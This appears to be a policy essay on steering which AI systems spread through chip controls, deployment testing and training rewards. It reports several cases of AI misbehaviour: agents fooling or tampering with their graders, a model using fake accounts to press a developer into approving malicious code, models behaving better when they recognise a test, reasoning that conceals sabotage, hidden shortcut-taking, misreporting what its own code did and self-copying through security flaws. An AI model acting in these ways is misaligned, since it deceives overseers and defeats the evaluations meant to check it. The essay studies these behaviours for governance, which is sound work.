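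The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to have some way of checking where they are. The options include inspections, statements by the company that owns the chips, and signals from the chips. In the usual design for signals, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal can travel faster, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This can show that a chip registered in Texas is not in Shanghai, but it is less useful for determining which of two neighbouring countries a chip is in.

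The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said in an interview that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 also mentions "periodic" audits, but Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows the date of an inspection can move the evidence beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason.

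Controls on computing power still have some effect when hardware is smuggled past them. A buyer who goes through intermediaries presumably pays more, waits longer and gets no support from the manufacturer, so imperfect controls work rather like a tax on the buyers they are meant to exclude.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Even without smuggling, limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If a government limits a developer to a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous capability requires today, then at that rate the developer would reach the capability with the same chips in about 27 months. Across the 95% interval, it would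 take 17 to 47 months.

Controls on computing power may still be worthwhile. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) pointed out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better algorithms also benefit the developers with the most chips. Those developers are likely to discover a dangerous capability first, so controls can give them time to prepare defences before others have it.

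A shortage of chips may also speed up the search for efficiency. Suppose one AI agent design needs 100 chips per customer and earns $10 million from each, while a leaner design needs 25 chips and earns $8 million. When chips are plentiful, the number of customers limits earnings, so the first design earns more. With only 1,000 chips, the first design can serve 10 customers and earn $100 million, while the leaner one can serve 40 and earn $320 million. The control on chips has changed the fitness criterion from earnings per customer to earnings per chip. It has also favoured the systems that will be hardest for the next control to stop, since they run on fewer chips.

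The best-known test case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, or about eight weeks, and cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Meta had used about eleven times as many chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Nvidia had made the H800 for China as a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the 2022 controls. DeepSeek's engineers devoted 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to managing those connections, which looks like a direct response to the restriction. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that its problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

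Scarcity probably does not explain most of the saving. V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, a technique that Google researchers developed years earlier with no shortage of chips. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic and supports export controls, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that costs were already falling about fourfold a year and that V3's cost roughly fit that trend. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would mean that some of the computing took place in American data centres. DeepSeek also bought its H800s legally, before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023, so V3 is a poor test of the stricter controls that followed.

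The details of V3 suggest that the restriction influenced how DeepSeek saved computing power, but the overall cost gives little sign that DeepSeek saved more than an unrestricted developer would have. Any effect came through incentives rather than selection, because DeepSeek's engineers knew which chips they had and designed for them.

OpenAI's allegation concerns *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chip controls do not prevent this, because the developer needs only an account with the stronger model's owner and enough computing power to train on the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on using their models' answers to train outside models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026). To enforce these limits, they have to identify which of their millions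 of customers are distilling their models.

Published weights are the largest gap in these controls, because anyone can download them, and adapting or running a model takes far fewer chips than training it did. The abandoned American control exempted published weights, and the Chinese draft would too, so a lineage of models that begins with a published one would escape both.

### Breeders and ecosystems

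The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels want to control the copying of AI systems. In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, they consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and systems spread if they copy themselves well.

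The distinction affects the choice of policy because a government can fine or sue a breeder who produces dangerous variants, while in an ecosystem there may be nobody to fine.

Researchers already breed AI systems by generating variations of a prompt or program, testing them, and keeping the best. The main evidence about ecosystems comes from small digital worlds. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. In Tierra, self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, with no assigned goal. Parasites appeared that avoided the resource-intensive work of copying by using their neighbours' code. Hosts that resisted the parasites appeared next, followed by parasites of the parasites.

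Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think breeding AI systems is less dangerous than letting them evolve in an ecosystem, but still not safe. Farmers select animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't help them escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape. They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do, because a system can pass on what it has learned, and developers can merge two models or borrow useful code from an unrelated one, somewhat as bacteria exchange genes for drug resistance. A system wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to cause harm, since the rabies virus manipulates animals far more complex than itself.

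*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that unless control is perfect, it selects most strongly for the ability to escape it, and gives antibiotic resistance as an example. The warning applies to every control on computing power or copying. Suppose a million copies of an agent are running without permission, and ten of them can hide from the scanner that investigators use. Each sweep deletes 99% of the visible copies. After three sweeps, about one visible copy and the ten hidden ones remain. The hidden type has gone from one in 100,000 copies to ten in eleven, and if the survivors multiply, the same scanner will be almost useless against their descendants.

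To control replication, the three authors would require a person's approval before an agent deploys or hosts itself. They would treat variants of a model as genetic material, recording and reviewing where each one comes from, including adapters (small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour) and merges of several models. They would also reshape selection pressures by testing routinely for deception, so that deceptive variants are less likely to spread. Their other proposals are licensing, staged releases and audits.

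### Is AI still domesticated?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who criticised Hendrycks's argument in an earlier paper with Simon Friederich, agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it is not happening. He says AI systems are domesticated, like dogs, and that companies, regulators and customers all favour obedient, helpful systems. One of the paper's main examples of a move towards an ecosystem is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own agents. Even this program keeps agents according to their scores on coding tests that people chose.

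Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had already argued that when weights are public, many users, hobbyists and competitors each select for different things, so the process looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, just as it was when thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan. If the people selecting AI models have different preferences, he argues, AI lineages should diverge rather than all become selfish. He regards someone who breeds a model for fraud as a human wrongdoer using a tool. He also denies that greater ability brings a wish to dominate, since decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control.

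Boudry is persuasive about who does the selecting, but controlling the copying of AI systems depends on whether anyone can stop a line of models from being copied. A farmer can slaughter his own herd, but a person who deletes a downloaded model removes only one copy, and every other breeder keeps theirs. Published models can therefore be domesticated in Boudry's sense and still be beyond the control of any government or developer. His argument is a better reason to hold individual breeders responsible than to leave copying unrestricted.

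Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered with the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They added that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, as a breeder judges an animal, and that tests of behaviour may miss a rare catastrophic failure. Researchers have also reported that, in tests, AI systems can copy themselves to other machines, sometimes by exploiting security flaws.

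In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels, and he thinks the precautionary principle ignores the benefits a society gives up. He also defends judging by behaviour, since breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a breeder who misjudged a dog could usually deal with the consequences, while Müller and colleagues are worried about failures that nobody could reverse, which weakens his reply.

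The two sides nevertheless agree on policy, since Boudry also endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. He expects somebody to release one eventually, by accident or on purpose, and thinks it would be very hard to eradicate. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither wins permanently and domesticated AI helps to hunt feral AI. The disagreement about whether evolution has begun therefore affects how urgent the ban is more than whether to have one.

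### When a system becomes a lineage

A ban needs a definition of what it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers check an agent, together with the software around it, for five properties:

- it can create copies or new instances of itself;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification;
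- something selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, sales or the ability to avoid detection;
- it can reach the outside world through a browser, a cloud account or a robot.

The check covers the software around the model because an agent can change while its model's weights stay the same. Rana and Singh cite an experimental agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. Such an agent might change within days of an inspector approving it.

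The proposed rules would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merges. They would also set conditions for release. An agent could not acquire cloud capacity on its own or deploy itself without supervision, and it would have to pass shutdown tests. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and an independent party would log risky actions.

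Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds but don't set a level for any of the five properties. A customer-service agent that keeps notes between conversations and gets a new version whenever sales fall already has some persistence, variation and selection, so a regulator would need to decide how much of each property is too much. Record-keeping also works best with developers who want to do it. If a fraudster strips the signature from a downloaded agent, its history is lost, so the signature protects people only if cloud companies refuse to run unsigned agents.

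### Gates under the two tests

Gates seem to belong to the selection framing, since they work on developers who do not care about penalties. In the two tests from the previous section, the results are less uniform:

| Gate | Fixed-behaviour test | Fixed-mix test |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export ban based on a company's home country | Passes: refused developers train smaller systems | Fails: a refused developer gains nothing by being careful |
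| Licence for data centres with Chinese customers | Passes if operators that break the rule lose their supply of chips | Passes: operators check customers to protect their next order |
| Chip-location checks | Fails unless somebody disables or stops supplying the missing chips | Passes: resellers expect to be caught |
| Lineage records | Fails on its own, because a record does not stop a copy | Passes: developers expect investigators to trace a harmful variant |
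| Ban on releasing self-replicating agents | Passes only if hosts already refuse to run them | Passes for firms with something to lose |

The fixed-behaviour test makes an export ban look more effective than it is, because it excludes changes in behaviour such as smuggling, distillation and more efficient design. It also assumes that suppliers will turn buyers away, although a chip maker earns money from every sale. Controlling access therefore still requires incentives, but they have to work on a few suppliers whom a government can find and punish, rather than on a large number of developers, some of them anonymous or out of reach. This is a real advantage with chips, but it disappears with published weights, because everyone who has a copy can supply others.

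### Who holds the gate

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that only a single highest decision-making authority could steer evolution in the long run. He called a world with such an authority a "singleton", and the authority could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. He imagined some agents that use part of their resources for things worth having for their own sake, such as art, play and friendship, and others that use everything for growth. If the first kind grows by 9% a year and the second by 10%, the first falls from half of the population to 1% in about 500 years. A state that protected its artists would fall behind states that did not. Bostrom concluded that under certain conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which agents are fit.

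Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reach a similar position from biology. Drawing on their reasoning about antibiotics, they want control over AI reproduction to be complete and centralised, because a single careless controller would give escaping variants somewhere to multiply.

The obvious objection is that whoever controls such a gate has enormous power, and could refuse chips to a critic or a commercial rival as easily as to a reckless developer. Bostrom acknowledged in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Competition between states is dangerous partly because the careless can win, but it also helps keep one government's mistake from affecting everyone. Selection would also continue among the people who want to run the gate. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power and threats to privacy among the main risks of governing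 compute.

The American controls give some idea of how a gatekeeper behaves. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. The government put it into force before inviting comments, and it was the third change of direction on chip exports in two years. Refusal depends on where a company has its headquarters, so the rule restricts a careful developer in Hangzhou but lets a careless one in California buy as many chips as it can afford. This may be sensible if the aim is to keep a military lead, but it favours safer systems only if American lineages are safer, which the rule does not test.

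China's draft suggests that other states will respond to one state's controls by building their own. Two rival sets of controls would be very different from the single power Bostrom describes, because each government would use its controls to help its own developers and would have no reason to slow them down.

The objection has less force against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because such a ban depends on what a system can do, whereas allocating chips means deciding who deserves them. A government could enforce the ban through cloud companies without learning what else their customers are working on. The government would still need every country with enough servers to enforce the ban too, because such an agent needs only one host that does not check for it.

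## Testing and licensing before deployment

A developer with enough chips to train an AI system may still need permission to release it. Deployment filters are the tests and licences that determine whether it can. They are meant to let safe systems spread and hold back unsafe ones, but examiners make mistakes, and an unsafe system can be good at passing tests. A government that wants safe systems to outcompete unsafe ones therefore has to decide both how accurate its tests must be and how harsh the consequences of failing them should be.

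### Four ways to respond to a filter

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat a filter as a penalty on the growth of systems that examiners judge unsafe. Their model counts AI in instances, each a fixed amount of computing power running one copy of a system. Each round of training and deployment lasts from three months to a year, and the resources an instance gains in one round produce more instances in the next. The model classifies instances by their behaviour, without assuming anything about motives. An *aligned* instance uses a share *c* of its resources to provide a service to people, while a *self-directed* instance uses all of its resources for its own growth.

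The penalty π is the share of its growth that an instance loses when examiners judge it self-directed. If failing a test shuts a system out of half its market, π is about 0.5, and if nobody may use it at all, π is 1. Examiners are wrong with probability ε. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI, and the growth factors below leave out the growth rate that all four have in common:

| Type | Response to the filter | Growth factor |
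|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Ignores the filter and escapes the penalty only when examiners make a mistake | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Compliant | Provides the service at cost *c*, but examiners sometimes penalise it by mistake | (1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Display | Stays self-directed and pays a cost c_D to look aligned | 1 − c_D |
| Escape | Pays a cost c_E to spread where the filter does not apply | 1 − c_E |

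Agents have already tried to get around an evaluation. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The type with the highest growth factor eventually takes over. Compliance beats self-direction when

(1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − (1 − ε)π

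Multiplying out and collecting the terms in π gives a lower bound on the penalty:

π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε)

If examiners make no mistakes, this condition is π > c, meaning the penalty must exceed the cost of behaving well. If they do make mistakes, the penalty must be larger, because they fail to punish some self-directed systems and punish some compliant ones.

There is also an upper bound. Display and escape cost the same however harsh the penalty is, but a compliant system loses more from each mistaken judgment as the penalty rises. Compliance beats both alternatives when (1 − c)(1 − επ) is greater than 1 minus the smaller of their two costs, which gives

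π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c))

In Lo and Zhao's example, alignment costs 0.10, display 0.15 and escape 0.20, and examiners are wrong 10% of the time. Compliance then wins only for penalties between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below that range, self-direction pays better. Above it, display does:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
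| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

### Accuracy before severity

The range of useful penalties depends heavily on the error rate. With the same three costs, it changes as follows:

| Error rate | Penalties at which compliance wins |
|---|---|
| 5% | Anything above 0.110, including a complete ban |
| 10% | 0.123 to 0.556 |
| 20% | 0.161 to 0.278 |
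| 30% | None |

No penalty favours compliance once the error rate reaches about 27%. Most licences amount to a complete ban on systems that fail, and in this example a ban favours compliance only if examiners are wrong less than about 5.6% of the time. A regulator whose tests are wrong 10% of the time could still get good results with a milder penalty. At 30% no penalty would work, so spending money on better tests would help more than toughening sanctions.

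Lo and Zhao use one error rate for two separable mistakes, clearing self-directed systems and penalising compliant ones. If examiners clear 30% of self-directed systems but penalise only 2% of compliant ones, compliance wins at any penalty above 0.147, including a ban. If the rates are swapped, compliance wins only at penalties between 0.141 and 0.185. Under a harsh filter, penalising compliant systems is therefore the more damaging mistake, because it removes the incentive to comply. A right of appeal would reduce such mistakes but also give self-directed systems a second chance to pass.

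The cost of faking also matters. If display cost 0.20 instead of 0.15, even a ban would favour compliance at an error rate of 10%. If display cost less than 0.10, it would cost less than complying, and no penalty would work, however accurate the examiners were with everyone else. Controls on servers raise the cost of escape, but they would change nothing in this example because display already costs less than escape.

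Selection alone would replace compliance with display slowly. At a penalty of 0.9, the ratio of display to compliance grows by a factor of 1.038 (0.850 ÷ 0.819) each round. Display would need about 124 rounds, or between 31 and 124 years, to rise from 1% of the two types' combined total to half. But a developer that works out its profits compares the same four numbers and can respond at once by choosing display for its next model, as it can with the charge on untested releases. Training can also produce display quickly. Lo and Zhao point to a 2025 experiment in which strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in a model's written reasoning led the model to hide the misbehaviour. Google has since reported a similar accident in its own training.

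The model is probably too favorable to licensing in one respect. It assumes that examiners judge each instance separately, so with an error rate of 10%, a compliant lineage is penalized on a tenth of its instances. A licensing authority usually judges a system once, and its decision covers every copy. A single wrong refusal could then end a compliant lineage, unless the developer can fix the fault and apply again. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because the costs and error rates are hard to estimate. Their model also leaves out systems that plan ahead, for example by trying to influence their evaluators.

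### Filters in Europe, China and Utah

The European Union's AI Act requires an assessment of *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, before developers put them on the market. Developers usually carry out the assessment themselves. Outside bodies mainly assess AI in products that already need outside approval, and some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Breaking the rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

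Self-assessment works almost entirely through incentives. A developer that ignored fines would pass its own system, so self-assessment fails the fixed-behaviour test unless a regulator later takes the system off the market. It also lets the developer, which gains from a pass, determine the error rate.

The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. It did so partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to meet the requirements. In Lo and Zhao's terms, a delay makes sense if it produces more accurate tests, although no penalty applies in the meantime. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must test them and report serious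 incidents, but do not need approval before release.

In China, the authorities take a direct part in deciding whether a service can be deployed. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard issued in 2024 required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

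But many of the questions concern political content, so passing is weak evidence that a system would not deceive its users or break into a computer. Developers can also tune a model to the kinds of questions they expect. Systems that a company uses only internally are exempt, so some of the most capable agents may never have to pass the test.

Utah is testing a prescribing AI under physician review that loosens in stages, much as drug trials move from a few patients to many. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review in October 2026, describes an AI from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments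 applied to the skin.

The stages give a usable estimate of the error rate. A system that made mistakes with 3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without one. No mistakes in 500 patients would suggest an error rate below about 0.6%. These figures apply to the version the physician checked, so the AI should return to the first stage after a major update. Since the patients are real, the AI also cannot pass by behaving well only in an artificial test.

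Staging works for acne because the wrong cream does limited harm and a physician can see the mistake. It would be a poor way to measure how often a system helps someone build a weapon. For dangers like that, evaluators have to invent situations, and a capable system may detect that they are invented.

### Systems that recognise a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment. That figure alone does not give an error rate for the tests, because a model that suspects a test everywhere, including in real use, may behave equally well in both. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real use and behaves differently as a result.

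Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge then scored whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested had influenced a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

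Researchers can measure the effect by changing what a model believes about its situation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong contributor, peralice (2026), put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat on a task. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who announced the test would have missed about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating. The result comes from a couple of days' work with one rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative.

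A 2025 study of OpenAI models found an effect in the same direction, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, September '25*. The researchers trained the models not to act covertly against their instructions, then edited the models' reasoning. Removing the suspicion of a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Part of the training's apparent success may therefore have been display. If a model can recognise a test almost effortlessly, the display cost in Lo and Zhao's formula falls below the cost of alignment, and harsher penalties cannot help.

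In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from the models' awareness of the test. Repeating the same test could not settle the question, since models would behave well in it under either explanation.

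A model that suspects a test can also behave worse, if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute (2026) recreated the July test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This could lead examiners to fail some systems that would have been safe in use, which is the mistake that hurts compliance most. But giving such a model the benefit of the doubt is hard to justify after an incident in which the target was a real person.

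Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it behaved well, but this check is getting weaker. UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning reveals. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the institute's report, write that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. In earlier UK AISI tests, Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match what it presented to the user in 65% of the cases where it carried on with sabotage it had already reasoned about, compared with 5–8% for two older Claude models.

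Evaluators can improve tests by building scenarios from records of real work, which are harder for a model to recognise as tests, and by examining the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to those internals because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has done so. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

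Nearly all of this evidence concerns bad behaviour that tests miss. Much less of it covers how often tests wrongly reject good systems, even though Lo and Zhao's upper bound depends on that rate. The two mistakes can be hard to tell apart. When a grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's answers as cheating, peralice first thought the grader had a bug, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported what its own code did.

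### Who pays for careful evaluation

Outside reviewers can check a developer's own tests, but usually on terms the developer has agreed to. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or training had worked. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that its models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

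The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. For a second review, in November, the company provided much more private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If a licence had depended on that threshold, an examiner who accepted Anthropic's assessment might have approved the models by mistake.

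This kind of work is expensive, and Lo and Zhao show why people may stop paying for it. In their model, some people take the trouble to tell aligned systems from self-directed ones and direct their support accordingly, while others support both alike. Everyone benefits when more systems are aligned, but only the careful people pay for the checking. Careful people gain ground only if

κ × b > cost of checking

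where b is the benefit that a person gets from aligned AI and κ is the share of it that only careful people receive. If aligned AI is worth 10 to each person, a fifth of that goes only to those who check, and checking costs 3, the private return is 2 and checking dies out. If everyone shares the benefit equally, κ is zero and checking always dies out. Even when κ is large enough, checking needs a critical mass, because a few careful people cannot make alignment pay, and without alignment there is no benefit to share.

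In Lo and Zhao's model, people inherit their habits, so carelessness spreads over generations, but budgets can change much faster. A hospital that tests AI diagnosis tools and publishes its results pays the full cost of testing, while rival hospitals read the results for free, so next year's managers may well cut the testing. Keeping the results secret would increase the hospital's own share of the benefit, but everyone else would lose. A licensing authority funded by a levy on all AI developers solves the problem more directly, since no developer can avoid paying by being careless.

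Examiners also need skills that do not depend on the systems they examine. In an extension of the model, the penalty people can impose is proportional to the share who keep such skills. That share settles at the chance of a major AI failure divided by the loss from staying independent. With a 6% chance of failure in each human generation and a loss of 30%, only 20% of people stay independent. If full independence would allow a penalty of 0.5, the actual penalty is 0.1, which is too small to favour compliance in the earlier example. More reliable AI makes the problem worse, because people see less need for independent skills. The numbers are invented, but the result is a reason to fund human examiners even when AI examiners seem to work well.

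### When the filter ends

If a government repeals a filter, or systems find enough computing power outside its reach, then by Lo and Zhao's Proposition 8 the mix of systems moves towards whatever grows fastest under the new conditions, regardless of the mix that the filter produced. If people then support all systems alike, aligned systems bear an alignment cost, c, and get no reward for it, so the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems is multiplied by 1 − c in each round without a general breakdown. With c at 0.05 and 50 such rounds in a human generation, the ratio falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, of its starting value.

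After the filter ends, the aligned share falls slowly at first and then faster. If aligned systems outnumber self-directed ones by 99 to 1 when it ends, they still make up 88% of the total after one human generation of 25 to 30 years, but only 37% after two. The effect would last longer if the filter had removed every self-directed system, but only until somebody trained a new one or released a saved copy.

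Erosion can be even slower if people still somewhat favour aligned systems. In all three such cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more over the first human generation. The long-run shares were 48%, 38% and 20%, and the population typically took 600 to 2,200 rounds, or at least 300 years, to get close to them. Little in today's AI industry will stay fixed for 300 years, so the long-run shares deserve less attention than the early years. A government that tested systems ten years after a repeal would find most of them aligned and might conclude that it had never needed the filter.

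These speeds assume that no developer reacts to the repeal, so the proposition is better read as an upper limit on how long good behaviour could last.

Something else has to reward alignment if it is to survive. Let s be the probability that people reward an aligned system, and 1 − s the probability that they reward a self-directed one by mistake. Full alignment wins if

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

where B is the size of the reward as a share of a system's normal earnings. With an alignment cost of 0.05, people who are right 95% of the time need to offer a reward of about 5.6%. At 80% accuracy the reward has to be 8.3%, and at 60% it has to be 25%. Buyers who choose carefully could provide such rewards without a licensing authority.

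Alignment can survive without rewards if it helps systems recover from breakdowns. Copies of a system share weights and servers, so one fault can disable all of them at once. If people first restart the systems that have served them well, a partly aligned lineage recovers better than an unaligned one. Suppose breakdowns happen in 2% of rounds and alignment costs 0.10. If people judge perfectly and the systems cannot repair themselves, selection favours an aligned share of 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 20%. It favours no alignment if people are right less than about 86% of the time, or if systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can restore them.

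Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of such numbers. Insurance alone produced enough alignment for the human population to keep growing in 2.4% of them, and adding a 20% reward raised that to 36.4%. They chose the ranges for illustration, so the percentages aren't probabilities, but rewards did far more than insurance. The rewards also need to begin before the filter ends. If aligned systems lose 5% a round for 50 rounds, and a later reward then lets them outgrow the others by 5% a round, they need another 53 rounds to recover.

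## What buyers, benchmarks and training reward

Most AI systems that disappear do so because something else scored higher, not because an official refused them. Training weakens behaviour that scores poorly, companies drop versions that do badly on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), and customers move to models they like better. A government or developer can therefore influence which systems spread by changing the fitness criterion, the measure people use to decide what to keep.

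A criterion usually measures a stand-in for what people want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out bitter berries. Bitterness stands in for poison, and the animal is safe as long as poisonous berries taste bitter. When people turn a stand-in into a target, it tends to stop measuring what they want, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. For example, when a school judges teachers by exam results, the teachers teach to the exam.

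### Rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) describes a model as a set of patterns that gain or lose influence through selection, so the patterns compete inside a single model. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, much as Price's equation separates the causes of change in a market.

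*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, which led training to select for the wrong behaviour. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as altering the test that checks a program. Suppose a grader gives 10 points for a successful shortcut and 7 for an honest attempt, but takes off 6 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut mentioned in the reasoning then scores 4, an honest attempt 7 and an unmentioned shortcut 10, so training favours taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

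Google's model moved in that direction. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The percentages come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

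The run was small and did not contribute to any product. But in a comparable run without visible reasoning for the penalty to act on, open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped discussing them openly. In Lo and Zhao's terms, Google had selected for display. Google now cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

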